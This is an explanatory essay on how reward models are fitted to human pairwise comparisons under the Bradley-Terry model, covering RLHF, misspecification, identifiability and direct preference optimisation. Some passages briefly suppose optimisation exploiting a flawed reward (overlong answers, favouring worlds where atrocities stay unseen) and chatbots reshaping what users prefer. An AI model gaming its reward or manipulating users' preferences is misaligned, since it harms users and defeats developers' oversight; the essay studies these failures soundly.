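# What a reward model learned from human comparisons measures, and where it goes wrong

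## How comparisons are turned into a reward

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives each output of an AI system a single number. Developers fit it to human judgements about which of two outputs is better, then train the system to produce outputs with high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF (reinforcement learning is training by trial and error towards a higher score). It is a standard way to turn a language model, which starts out predicting the next word, into an assistant that follows instructions.

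Judges only make choices, so a statistical model has to infer the rewards from them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, whose formula the mathematician Ernst Zermelo first wrote down in the 1920s to rate chess players. The conclusions we can draw from the rewards depend on how well that formula describes the way people choose.

### From one choice to a data set

The modern method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players on tasks for which nobody knew how to write a reward by hand, such as a backflip. Having a person score the agent throughout its training would have taken hundreds or thousands of hours. So they showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better.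 Each answer took three to five seconds, and about an hour of answers was enough for the backflip. The contractors could also call the clips equal, which counted as half a vote for each, or incomparable, and the researchers dropped incomparable pairs. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some of the tasks. They described the reward fitted to these answers as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments", meaning an unobserved quantity that a statistical model posits to explain observations.

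For language models, people compare texts instead of clips. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used posts from the website Reddit. In one post, a young man asks for tips before a first date at the beach. One machine-written summary mentions that he met the girl a few days ago and includes his question about what to bring; another mentions a bicycle ride and his nerves. A judge picks the summary that better conveys the post to somebody who will read only the summary. The data set records the post, the two summaries and the choice, but not how much better the winner was or why. The researchers published 64,832 comparisons of this kind.

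Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers train GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the developers fit a reward model to the rankings. This reward model is itself a language model, with the layer that outputs word probabilities removed and a single number in its place.
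3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model from stage 1 so that its responses earn more reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from where it started.

The reward is inferred from judges' choices entirely in stage 2. Judges sometimes disagree, and the contractors who produced the InstructGPT data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A rule that the better response always wins could not account for this disagreement, so the model has to assign each response a probability of being chosen.

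### The formula and the loss

Write $x$ for the prompt, $A$ and $B$ for the two responses, and $r(x,A)$ for the reward of $A$. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two rewards are equal. The expression $\sigma(r(x,A)-r(x,B))$ can also be written as $e^{r(x,A)}/(e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)})$.

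| Reward of A minus reward of B | Probability that the judge chooses A | Odds on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 |

The reward difference is thus the logarithm of the odds, or log odds. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, which is a gap of 2.3 on the reward scale. The 72.6% agreement rate in InstructGPT can also be converted to a reward gap. If every pair were equally hard and the judges chose independently, each judge would pick the favourite about 84% of the time, a gap of roughly 1.6. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

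Training runs the formula backwards. For each comparison, let $y_w$ be the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the data. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the judge in fact did. If the winner already had a lead of 2, the loss is 0.13. With equal rewards it is 0.69, and if the loser had the lead of 2 it is 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most. Each training step pushes the two rewards apart in the direction of the judge's choice, and pushes harder the less probable that choice was under the current rewards.

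Suppose 100 judges compare the same two responses and 70 choose $A$. In training, those 70 choices raise $A$'s reward relative to the other response's, and the other 30 lower it. These effects balance when the formula gives $A$ a probability of 70%, which happens when the gap between the two rewards is $\log(70/30)$, or about 0.85.

This is logistic regression, the usual method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome is whether $A$ won, and the predictors are the differences between the features of $A$ and those of $B$. In the simplest case, the competitors have no features, only one unknown score each. *Ludometrics* (2018), a study of luck in games, uses this form of the model, with +1 for one player and −1 for the other in each row of the data. A reward model replaces the list of scores with a neural network that computes the score from the text.

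Reward modelling needs the network because each response is compared so few times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a public contest in which people vote between the answers of competing chatbots. The contest collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, so each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-modelling data set, each response is compared with only one other, once. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the network can only give a response a sensible score by learning from others that resemble it.

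### Two derivations

Any S-shaped curve would turn reward gaps into probabilities. The reasons for choosing the logistic curve come from two different accounts of how people choose.

In what economists call a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility, but the judge perceives it with some error and picks whichever option seems better at the time. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone was thinking of people comparing weights, shades of grey or specimens of handwriting. He noticed that the same person gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and he used the size of that inconsistency as his unit of measurement. He assumed that the errors followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). He called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct".

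To get Bradley-Terry, replace the bell curve with the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided relative with a longer tail on the right. Let the perceived utility of $A$ be $r_A + \varepsilon_A$, where the error $\varepsilon_A$ falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$, and likewise for $B$ with an independent error. Abbreviate $e^{r_A}$ as $\pi_A$. The perceived utility of $A$ then falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-\pi_A e^{-t})$, and the chance that $A$ seems better is

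$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp(-\pi_B e^{-t})\;\pi_A e^{-t}\exp(-\pi_A e^{-t})\,dt = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B}.$$

The integral covers every level $t$ that $A$ might reach, multiplying the probability density of $A$ at $t$ by the probability that $B$ falls below $t$. The two exponentials combine into one, so the result is simple.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports a 1960s argument for the Gumbel distribution. If a sensation is built from many small stimuli, averaging them leads to the normal distribution, while taking the strongest usually leads to the Gumbel. Neither seems a good description of how someone compares two summaries, but the choice seldom matters much. *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) says it makes "very little" practical difference, and once their scales are matched,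 the logistic and normal curves stay within about one percentage point of each other. The relative difference is larger in the tails. At a gap of 5, the worse response wins one comparison in 150 under the logistic curve and about one in 600 under the matched normal curve.

The error can also come from differences between judges. In the interpretation Sun and colleagues describe, each judge is perfectly consistent but has a personal bias towards each response, and the randomness comes from which judge gets the pair. This interpretation leads to the same formula.

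The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce took a different route in 1959, without using utilities or errors. Under his choice axiom, the odds of choosing $A$ over $B$ stay the same whatever other options are available. If people offered $A$, $B$ and $C$ choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, then without $C$ they must choose $A$ with probability $50/(50+30)$, or 62.5%. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of each option's share as its reward. The axiom seems least plausible when options are similar, since a near-copy of $A$ ought to draw its support mostly from $A$, which would change the odds of $A$ over $B$.

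For data made of pairs, the only testable claim in both derivations is that the odds of $A$ beating $B$, multiplied by the odds of $B$ beating $C$, equal the odds of $A$ beating $C$. If $A$ beats $B$ 73% of the time and $B$ beats $C$ 73% of the time, then $A$ must beat $C$ 88% of the time.

Hamilton and colleagues collect well over a dozen other derivations of the Bradley-Terry formula, and one more applies directly to machine-made data. Suppose a developer builds comparisons without asking anybody, by independently drawing every "winner" from one text generator and every "loser" from another. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry then holds exactly, and that a text's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the "winner" generator divided by its probability under the "loser" generator.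 A perfect fit therefore does not show that the rewards measure anyone's utility.

### What the formula assumes

The phrase "the Bradley-Terry assumption" covers at least six assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

- Each output has one number. A response to a given prompt carries the same reward whoever judges it and whatever it is up against.
- Only the difference matters. Two superb answers one unit apart and two dreadful answers one unit apart both split the judges 73 to 27.
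- The link function, which turns a reward difference into a choice probability, is logistic. Mistakes therefore die out as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their own contractors, and assumed a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, which caps the better clip's probability at 95%.
- The noise scale, meaning how random choices are for a given reward difference, is the same for every pair and every judge. A more general formula is $\sigma(\beta(r_A - r_B))$, where a higher $\beta$, the inverse temperature, means less random choices. Ordinary training fixes $\beta$ at 1 for a pair of limericks and for a pair of long proofs, for a fresh judge and for a tired one. Thurstone let every specimen have its own spread of errors, and made the spreads equal only in a simplified case that he thought fit for "rather coarse scaling".
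- Choices are independent of one another once the rewards are fixed. Rankings violate this. A contractor who ranks nine responses generates 36 pairs, but there are only 362,880 ways to rank nine things, against nearly 69 billion ways for 36 separate choices to fall out. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.
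- The order of presentation has no effect. Swapping the two responses must turn a probability of 73% into one of exactly 27%. A judge who takes the left-hand response when in doubt breaks the rule, and the regression has no constant term that could absorb the habit.

Thurstone anticipated one of the difficulties. He thought pooling a group's judgements was safe unless its members were "split in some curious way", with some biased towards a certain feature of the item being judged and others against it.

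### Three kinds of error

A fitted reward can be wrong for reasons that call for quite different remedies.

Too little data can make the fitted reward wrong. Suppose 60% of all judges would prefer $A$ to $B$, and a developer asks ten of them. There is about a one in six chance that $B$ gets more votes than $A$, and the fitted reward will then rank them in the wrong order. Asking more judges makes this less likely. Very small samples also cause a second problem. If $A$ wins its only comparison, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap between the two rewards grows, so no finite gap is best. Hamilton and colleagues note that when each response has its own separate score, the scores stay finite only if, however the responses are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Data in which every response appears only once don't meet this condition, so the network's shared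 parameters and limits on its training have to keep the rewards from growing without limit.

Adding more judges does not help when a quantity is not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, assuming the model is true, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it down to a set of values. Rewards of 3 and 1 give the same choice probability, 88%, as rewards of 103 and 101, so comparisons cannot show which pair is correct. Developers therefore choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A reward of zero in their model therefore does not mean "worthless" or "neutral".

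The remaining error is misspecification. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data. Suppose 70% of judges prefer a brief response to a funny one, 70% prefer the funny one to a thorough one, and 70% prefer the thorough one to the brief one. The first two results put the brief response 1.7 units above the thorough one, which implies that 84% of judges should prefer the brief one, but only 30% do. Pukdee and colleagues state the exact condition that fails here, which is that each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds in every pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. No such numbers exist for these judges, and collecting more comparisons would not change that. Training will still return a reward for each response, and the rewards themselves will not show that the model is misspecified.

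## What the estimated reward is supposed to explain

Bradley-Terry training gives every output a number, and researchers then have to decide what the number measures. They have been vague about this. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on getting AI systems to follow human values and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize similarly loose use of the word "reward", which researchers apply to desires, goals, intentions and biological signals. The vagueness matters because a number that correctly measures one thing can be wrong as a measure of another.

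### Five readings

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether a mole that has changed colour is dangerous. Response A is warm, fluent and reassuring. Response B is blunt and correctly tells the person to see a doctor. Judges who spend a minute on the pair choose A 60% of the time, so training sets A's estimated reward 0.41 above B's. That 0.41 could be an estimate of any of five things.

| Reading of the reward | The estimate is correct if | Evidence against it |
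|---|---|---|
| A summary that predicts choices | the predicted percentages match how often judges choose each response | new comparisons come out at other percentages |
| One judge's utility | her choices follow from how much she wants each outcome, plus noise | the same numbers fail to predict her other choices |
| A judge's deliberative reward | it matches the value she would assign after taking in all the relevant information | she reverses her choices after more time or a fact-check |
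| Average welfare of a population | a gap equals the average benefit to the people affected | the people who got the "better" response end up worse off |
| Quality as the labelling instructions define it | it matches what a careful reader of the instructions would conclude | experts who apply the instructions point by point rank the responses differently |

The 0.41 is plainly correct only under the first reading, where the one thing to check is whether 60% of new judges also choose A. If they do, the number predicts judges' choices accurately, as a good chess rating predicts the results of games.

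The utility reading is weaker because the judge isn't the one with the mole. She may be picking the answer she would enjoy reading, or the one she thinks her employer wants her to pick. A utility should also apply to her other choices, including gambles. If three responses have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, a judge who maximises expected utility should be indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and a coin toss between the other two. Ordinary comparison data contain no gambles, so they can't test this.

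*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) defines the deliberative reward as the evaluation the developer wants from a judge who has processed all the relevant information and applies the intended criterion. A judge who looked up the warning signs of skin cancer would presumably put B first, which would mean the fitted gap has the wrong sign. A developer could check this by giving some judges an hour and a medical reference book. A reversal would be strong evidence against the fitted reward, but agreement would be weaker evidence for it, because nobody can be sure that an hour was enough.

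Of the things the estimated reward might represent, average welfare is the furthest from the comparison data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would personally enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes, and adding up their answers might be a fair measure of their immediate enjoyment, but it leaves out the copyright holders. Log odds are also the wrong unit for welfare because they measure how consistently judges choose, so a pair of responses that splits the judges evenly gets a gap of zero even if one response would lead to some patients' deaths. When judges disagree, someone must also decide how much each person's benefit should count.

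The instruction reading seems the best description of how companies collect their data. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as aligned with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this kind of language misdescribes what contractors do. Contractors answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions, so they are judging "goodness-of-a-kind", such as how good something is as a summary, rather than how good it is for them or overall. This reading requires instructions that settle the answer. If the instructions ask for helpfulness and harmlessness without saying how to trade one off against the other, two careful graders can rank a pair in opposite orders without either making a mistake, and there is then no correct gap between the responses to estimate.

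### The comparison with intelligence tests

Psychologists have had this problem with test scores for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a single underlying ability, general intelligence, to explain it. In the one-factor model that grew out of this work, a person's score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i F + e_i,$$

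where $F$ is the person's factor, $\lambda_i$ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_i$ is noise. The factor is the common cause of all the scores. The noise on each test is independent of the noise on the others, so for somebody who already knew $F$, a child's mark in French would carry no further information about the mark in mathematics.

The correlations between tests can show that a one-factor model is wrong. If the factor and the scores all have a variance of 1, the model requires the correlation between two tests to equal the product of their loadings. For four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the correlation must be 0.56 between the first two and 0.30 between the last two, and those multiply to 0.168. The other two ways of pairing the tests must give the same product (0.48 times 0.35, and 0.40 times 0.42). If they don't, one factor can't explain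 the scores. Comparisons can test the Bradley-Terry model in the same way, because it requires the odds of A beating C to equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C.

Scores that pass the test may still have no common cause. Insomnia, tiredness and poor concentration tend to occur together. One explanation is that depression, which isn't observed directly, causes all three. Many psychologists think instead that the symptoms cause one another. For example, bad sleep makes a person tired, and tiredness makes it hard to concentrate. The correlations can be the same in either case.

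Even if there is a common cause, it may be misnamed. An arithmetic test of word problems could have a single factor that is partly reading ability. That factor would predict scores on other word problems very well, but scores on sums written in figures less well.

Xing proves that this can happen to a reward without leaving any trace in the comparisons. Let $R^*$ be the deliberative reward. Suppose the judges' log odds are $\beta$ times the difference in $R^*$, plus a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. If the default also comes down to one number per response, $b$, then Bradley-Terry fits the choices perfectly, with

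$$r = \beta R^* + b.$$

In the mole example, suppose B's deliberative reward is 1 higher than A's, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the judges' liking for reassurance adds 0.91 to A's estimated reward. A's estimated reward is then higher than B's by 0.91 minus 0.5, or 0.41. The estimated reward predicts every percentage correctly and passes the test of multiplied odds, but it ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

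A psychologist can look for patterns in what the factor leaves unexplained, because each test-taker answers many questions. A developer usually has only one comparison per response, which leaves little to examine. But a developer who records which judge made each choice can check whether the people who preferred the reassuring answer about the mole also prefer reassuring answers elsewhere. If they do, the variation in choices that the reward leaves unexplained isn't independent noise.

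### Steinhardt's argument

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt put the problem in general terms. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, starts from a distinction that economists make. A reduced-form model goes straight from the circumstances, $x$, to what people do, $y$. A structural model puts an unobserved variable $z$ in between, such as a shopper's utilities. Anyone can turn the second kind of model into the first by summing over the possible values of $z$:

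$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y, z \mid x).$$

The predictions stay the same without $z$, so we keep $z$ because we want to know what it is. For a reward model, $x$ is the prompt with its two responses, $y$ is the choice, and $z$ is the pair of rewards.

If the model is well specified, the parameters that predict best will also give the right answer about $z$, given enough data and some technical conditions. Misspecification removes that guarantee. Steinhardt illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a curve. For the curve $y = x^2$, the best line has a slope of 1 if the $x$ values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 5 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 3. More data won't settle which slope is correct, because the curve has no single slope.

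The fitted $z$ may not be even a rough estimate of what a shopper wants. Steinhardt calls the assumption that it is "a notational sleight of hand". Naming a variable "the utility function" doesn't make it the shopper's utility function, and she may not have wants that any utility function could represent. People are more likely to make this mistake than to mistake the slope for a fact about the curve, because a shopper really may want some things more than others, whatever the model leaves out.

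His example is a model that infers utilities from the drinks people buy, with no record of the outside temperature. To put figures on it, take a customer who picks a cold drink over a hot one on 90% of warm days and 30% of cool days, with as many warm days as cool. Overall she picks the cold drink 60% of the time, so the fitted gap is 0.41. Her actual gap is 2.2 on warm days and −0.85 on cool ones, so the fitted gap isn't right on any day. Steinhardt lists three distortions that the missing temperature could cause:

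- Something the model does record may get the credit. If the shop discounts iced tea in summer, the model may attribute the switch to price.
- The estimates of utility may become more uncertain, so that the customer's tastes look unsettled when only the weather has changed.
- The utilities may move closer together, so that ordinary noise can account for her switching. Her two actual gaps average 0.67, well above the fitted 0.41.

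A standard reward model gives each response a single number and has a fixed noise scale, so the second distortion can't show up in its output. The remaining distortions are credit for the wrong feature and gaps between scores that are too small.

### Is prediction enough?

One reply is to stop trying to infer $z$. A developer who treats the reward as a summary of choices can check whether it predicts new choices and leave the question of what judges want to psychologists. Machine learning is also good at prediction. One reader of Steinhardt's post argued that if a straight line didn't fit a parabola, a capable enough learner would try other curves until one did.

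That works for parabolas, but it helps less with rewards. A larger network can compute a more complicated score from the text, but the formula still turns differences between scores into probabilities. A model without the formula could predict each choice directly from the two texts, perhaps very well, but it wouldn't supply the single number per response that the next stage of training uses.

Steinhardt's own answer is that we should trust a value of $z$ if it predicts well in many settings that could have arisen, as well as in the one that produced the data. For the drinks, those settings would include a discount in January and a heatwave without a discount. Any feature of a utility that could affect behaviour in one of these settings would then have to be right. He admits that it is unclear how to train for this, because we have no data from settings that never occurred. Another reader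 objected that counterfactuals don't get around misspecification, since a model of them needs to be correctly specified too. That seems a fair point about how to find a good $z$, which is a separate problem from Steinhardt's standard for judging one.

Both positions have to deal with the fact that developers use the reward to select new outputs, which can be quite unlike the ones judges compared. Suppose the judges saw answers of 50 to 200 words and preferred longer ones, and the fitted reward rises by 1 for every 100 words. The reward predicts their choices perfectly on further pairs of that kind. A search through thousands of candidates then finds an answer of 1,000 words. Its reward is 8 units above that of a 200-word answer, so the formula predicts that judges will choose it more than 99.9% of the time. That prediction is badly wrong if judges lose patience with answers longer than 300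 words.

Someone who cares only about prediction can accept this example, because the reward made a false prediction that showing judges the 1,000-word answer would expose. But accepting it means that accuracy on held-out pairs from the original data isn't enough evidence for this use of the reward, which is a large part of Steinhardt's argument. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the wider difficulty the "value generalization problem": people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI system has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample.

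The mole is a harder case for the predictive view. If the same hurried judges saw any answers the search finds, they may well keep choosing the reassuring ones, as the reward predicts. The error would show only if the judges' circumstances changed, for example if they had more time or a doctor's advice. A developer has a reason to include that setting only if the reward was meant to represent something besides hurried choices. Steinhardt's standard therefore can't replace a decision about what the reward is for, because that decision determines which settings count.

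### Things that judges care about but cannot see

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the problem is more severe than Steinhardt suggests. Steinhardt is concerned that the AI system has a wrong model of the person. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) adds that the person may have a wrong model of the world, and that her values refer to things in that model.

He generously assumes that people are ideal decision-makers, who maximise expected utility, $E[u(X)]$. The variables in $X$ include many things a person never observes directly, such as whether strangers are happy or whether a smile is genuine. She wants the strangers to be happy, not just to believe they are. But her choices depend only on the expectation, which is her own estimate. If two answers about the mole both seem 90% likely to be right to her, she will choose between them more or less at random, even if one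 is right and the other is dangerous.

In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as one without a genocide. The person gives a low rank to other worlds, where mass graves appear in news photographs. A system that learned from these rankings might come to favour worlds in which mass killings stay out of the news.

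Sometimes nothing we learn later could correct the answer. Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch our names on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. We would care a lot whether the names were on it, but we might never find out.

Some of the things people value may not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that adopts her model of the world will predict badly, but a better model contains no ghosts, so it is unclear what her values would apply to.

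The most developed reply is in a review posted under the essay. The reviewer points out that people learn, so a person's picture of the world is better understood as a starting point that she revises. In the reviewer's formal version, she defines her reward $r$ on the states of a loose, general model. Every detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map $\iota$ from its states to the loose ones, and the reward of a detailed state $s$ is $r(\iota(s))$. Her values then make sense whichever of her initial hypotheses turns out to be true. This removes much of the paradox, but it doesn't provide a way to find the loose model or the maps. The reviewer also leaves open what an AI system could learn when two hypotheses fit all the observations equally well.

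People already deal with a version of this problem. A patient can reasonably believe that a psychiatrist is a better judge of her depression than she is, even if she can't say what depression consists of. She has some idea of what it would mean for someone else to track what she cares about.

Ghosts probably matter little for most labelling work. Judges and developers both understand what it means for a summary to leave out the writer's question, and Wentworth agrees that a concept like "tree" picks out a pattern that even an alien could recognise. The difference between an estimate and the fact matters much more often. A reward model learns from what judges thought of the responses, so even a model that fits their judgments perfectly can inherit their factual mistakes.

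### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make two criticisms that are easy to confuse. The first is that a utility function may be unable to represent people's preferences. The second is that preferences are the wrong thing to aim for, however we represent them.

The first criticism is about options that people can't compare. A person might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither, without thinking them equally good. One sign of this is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice, whereas it would if the two were equally good. Suppose judges split evenly between $A$ and $B$, and choose an improved version of $A$ over the original 88% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, they must also choose the improved version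 over $B$ 88% of the time. If they stay near 50%, no reward function fits all three comparisons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. Reward-modelling data can easily hide them. Christiano and colleagues, for example, dropped the pairs that contractors had marked incomparable. When judges have to choose, a pair they can't compare may look the same as a tie in the data.

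A defender of utility might answer that rational preferences have no gaps, because a trader could lead a person with gaps through a series of swaps that leaves her worse off. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the fullest version of this argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following Elliott Thornley, reply that such a person can avoid the loss by refusing any offer she likes less than something she has already turned down. The dispute may not matter much for reward models, because it is about how an ideally rational agent would choose, while the Bradley-Terry model relies on an assumption about how paid judges actually choose.

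Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a better defence themselves. In a narrow task, people are usually willing to trade one value against another, and a single number can represent the result. For example, they weigh quality against cost when they buy groceries, and correctness against verbosity when they check a homework answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using such a reward for everything a general-purpose assistant does.

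Their second criticism, which applies even if everyone's preferences are complete, is that a preference is only an ordering and leaves out the reasons behind it. One judge may choose the blunt answer about the mole because it is honest and another because it is short, and the two will disagree when an honest answer is also long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three steps: a person evaluates the options on each value separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides. In practice this could mean fitting a separate reward model for each value and weighting the models differently in different contexts. They recommend targeting the standards appropriate to a role, such as that of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to negotiate.

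The proposal from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues may not remove the measurement problem. They suggest training assistants to comply with human judgements of ideal assistance, and they describe preferences as data from which machines can learn an approximation of the standards. If those data are comparisons, a developer must still fit a model to them, and hurried judges can misapply a standard just as they can misreport a preference. But the developer would check the reward against the agreed standards rather than the judges' preferences, so a judge who sincerely likes the reassuring answer could be wrong.

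Judges may also lack a settled preference before anyone asks. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that part of what people value lies in how they divide up their options. Her example is Masha, who has given up religious law but still plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?", and who may eat a different meal than if she had asked "spicy or not?". Similarly, two judges comparing the same texts face different decisions if one asks which answer is kinder and the other asks which is more accurate. Aronowitz cites the philosopher Johanna Thoma's point that inferring preferences from choices takes for granted what the person sees as her options. A comparison data set usually doesn't record which question the judge was asking herself.

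The AI system may also change what people prefer. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so an approach that only tries to satisfy expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects its users from one that has shaped what they want. If people come to expect reassurance after years of using reassuring chatbots, later judges will choose the reassuring answer about the mole more often, and a reward fitted to their choices could predict those choices very accurately.

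## What comparisons can determine when the model is true

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and a developer can collect unlimited comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then recovers the true choice percentage for every pair that judges see. But these percentages don't determine the rewards, because many different sets of rewards produce them.

For example, judges might compare three responses, A, B and C, to a prompt that asks for a limerick. They choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit these percentages perfectly, but so do other sets of rewards.

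### A separate zero for every prompt

Because only differences count, rewards of 102, 101 and 100 fit the limericks equally well. The added number can also be a different one for each prompt. Let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$, where $f$ is any function of the prompt alone. Then

$$r'(x,A) - r'(x,B) = r(x,A) + f(x) - r(x,B) - f(x) = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

So if the limericks score 2, 1 and 0, three answers to a tax question might score 52, 51 and 50, or −48, −49 and −50, and judges would make the same choices either way. The developer can't tell from the scores whether the worst tax answer does its job better than the best limerick. She also can't set one cut-off score for all prompts and have the assistant withhold anything below it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticizes Bradley-Terry reward models for giving no trusted threshold for an acceptable response. The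 developer can still compare two assistants' average rewards on the same set of prompts, because each $f(x)$ cancels. But if users have started asking about different things since last month, the average reward may change for that reason alone.

A trained network outputs a definite number for every response, but the judges' comparisons don't determine the part of that number that depends only on the prompt. That part comes from the network's starting weights and from side effects of learning the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Some developers adopt the convention of shifting the rewards so that they average zero on every prompt. This amounts to assuming that average responses to different prompts are equally good, for example that the average answer to a tax question is as good as the average limerick.

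### Direct preference optimisation

One popular training method depends on this ambiguity. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They start from the usual training goal, reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$, and let $\tau$ be the weight on the penalty. (Rafailov and colleagues write $\beta$ for this weight, but it isn't the inverse temperature.) The model that best achieves the goal is

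$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x).$$

The sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, so it is too large to compute in practice. But $\tau \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the remaining term into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the reward, and train $\pi$ directly.

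*Direct Preference Optimization* calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some $f(x)$. Equivalent functions predict the same choices, and the same model is best for both under the penalised goal, so the lost constant does not matter for finding that model. If the starting model gives every response some probability, each family of equivalent functions has exactly one member of the form $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the one for which $Z(x)$ equals 1.

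Suppose the starting model writes limericks A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and $\tau$ is 1. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, $Z$ is 4.71, and the best model writes A 78% of the time. The rewards implied by direct preference optimisation are then 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same implied rewards. If the starting model had instead written A 20% of the time and C 50%, A's implied reward would be 0.97, even though the judges' preferences were the same. The zero point therefore depends on the starting model, and a positive implied reward means only that a response is more likely than it was before training.

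### Weak preferences or careless judges

In the more general formula $\sigma(\beta(r_A - r_B))$, the inverse temperature $\beta$ and the rewards appear only as a product. For example, a careful judge with a $\beta$ of 4 might care little which limerick wins, so her rewards for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A careless judge with a $\beta$ of 0.5 might care a great deal, so his rewards are 4, 2 and 0. Multiplying each judge's rewards by $\beta$ gives 2, 1 and 0 for both. Both will choose A over C 88% of the time, and we couldn't tell them apart even if they judged the same pair a million times.

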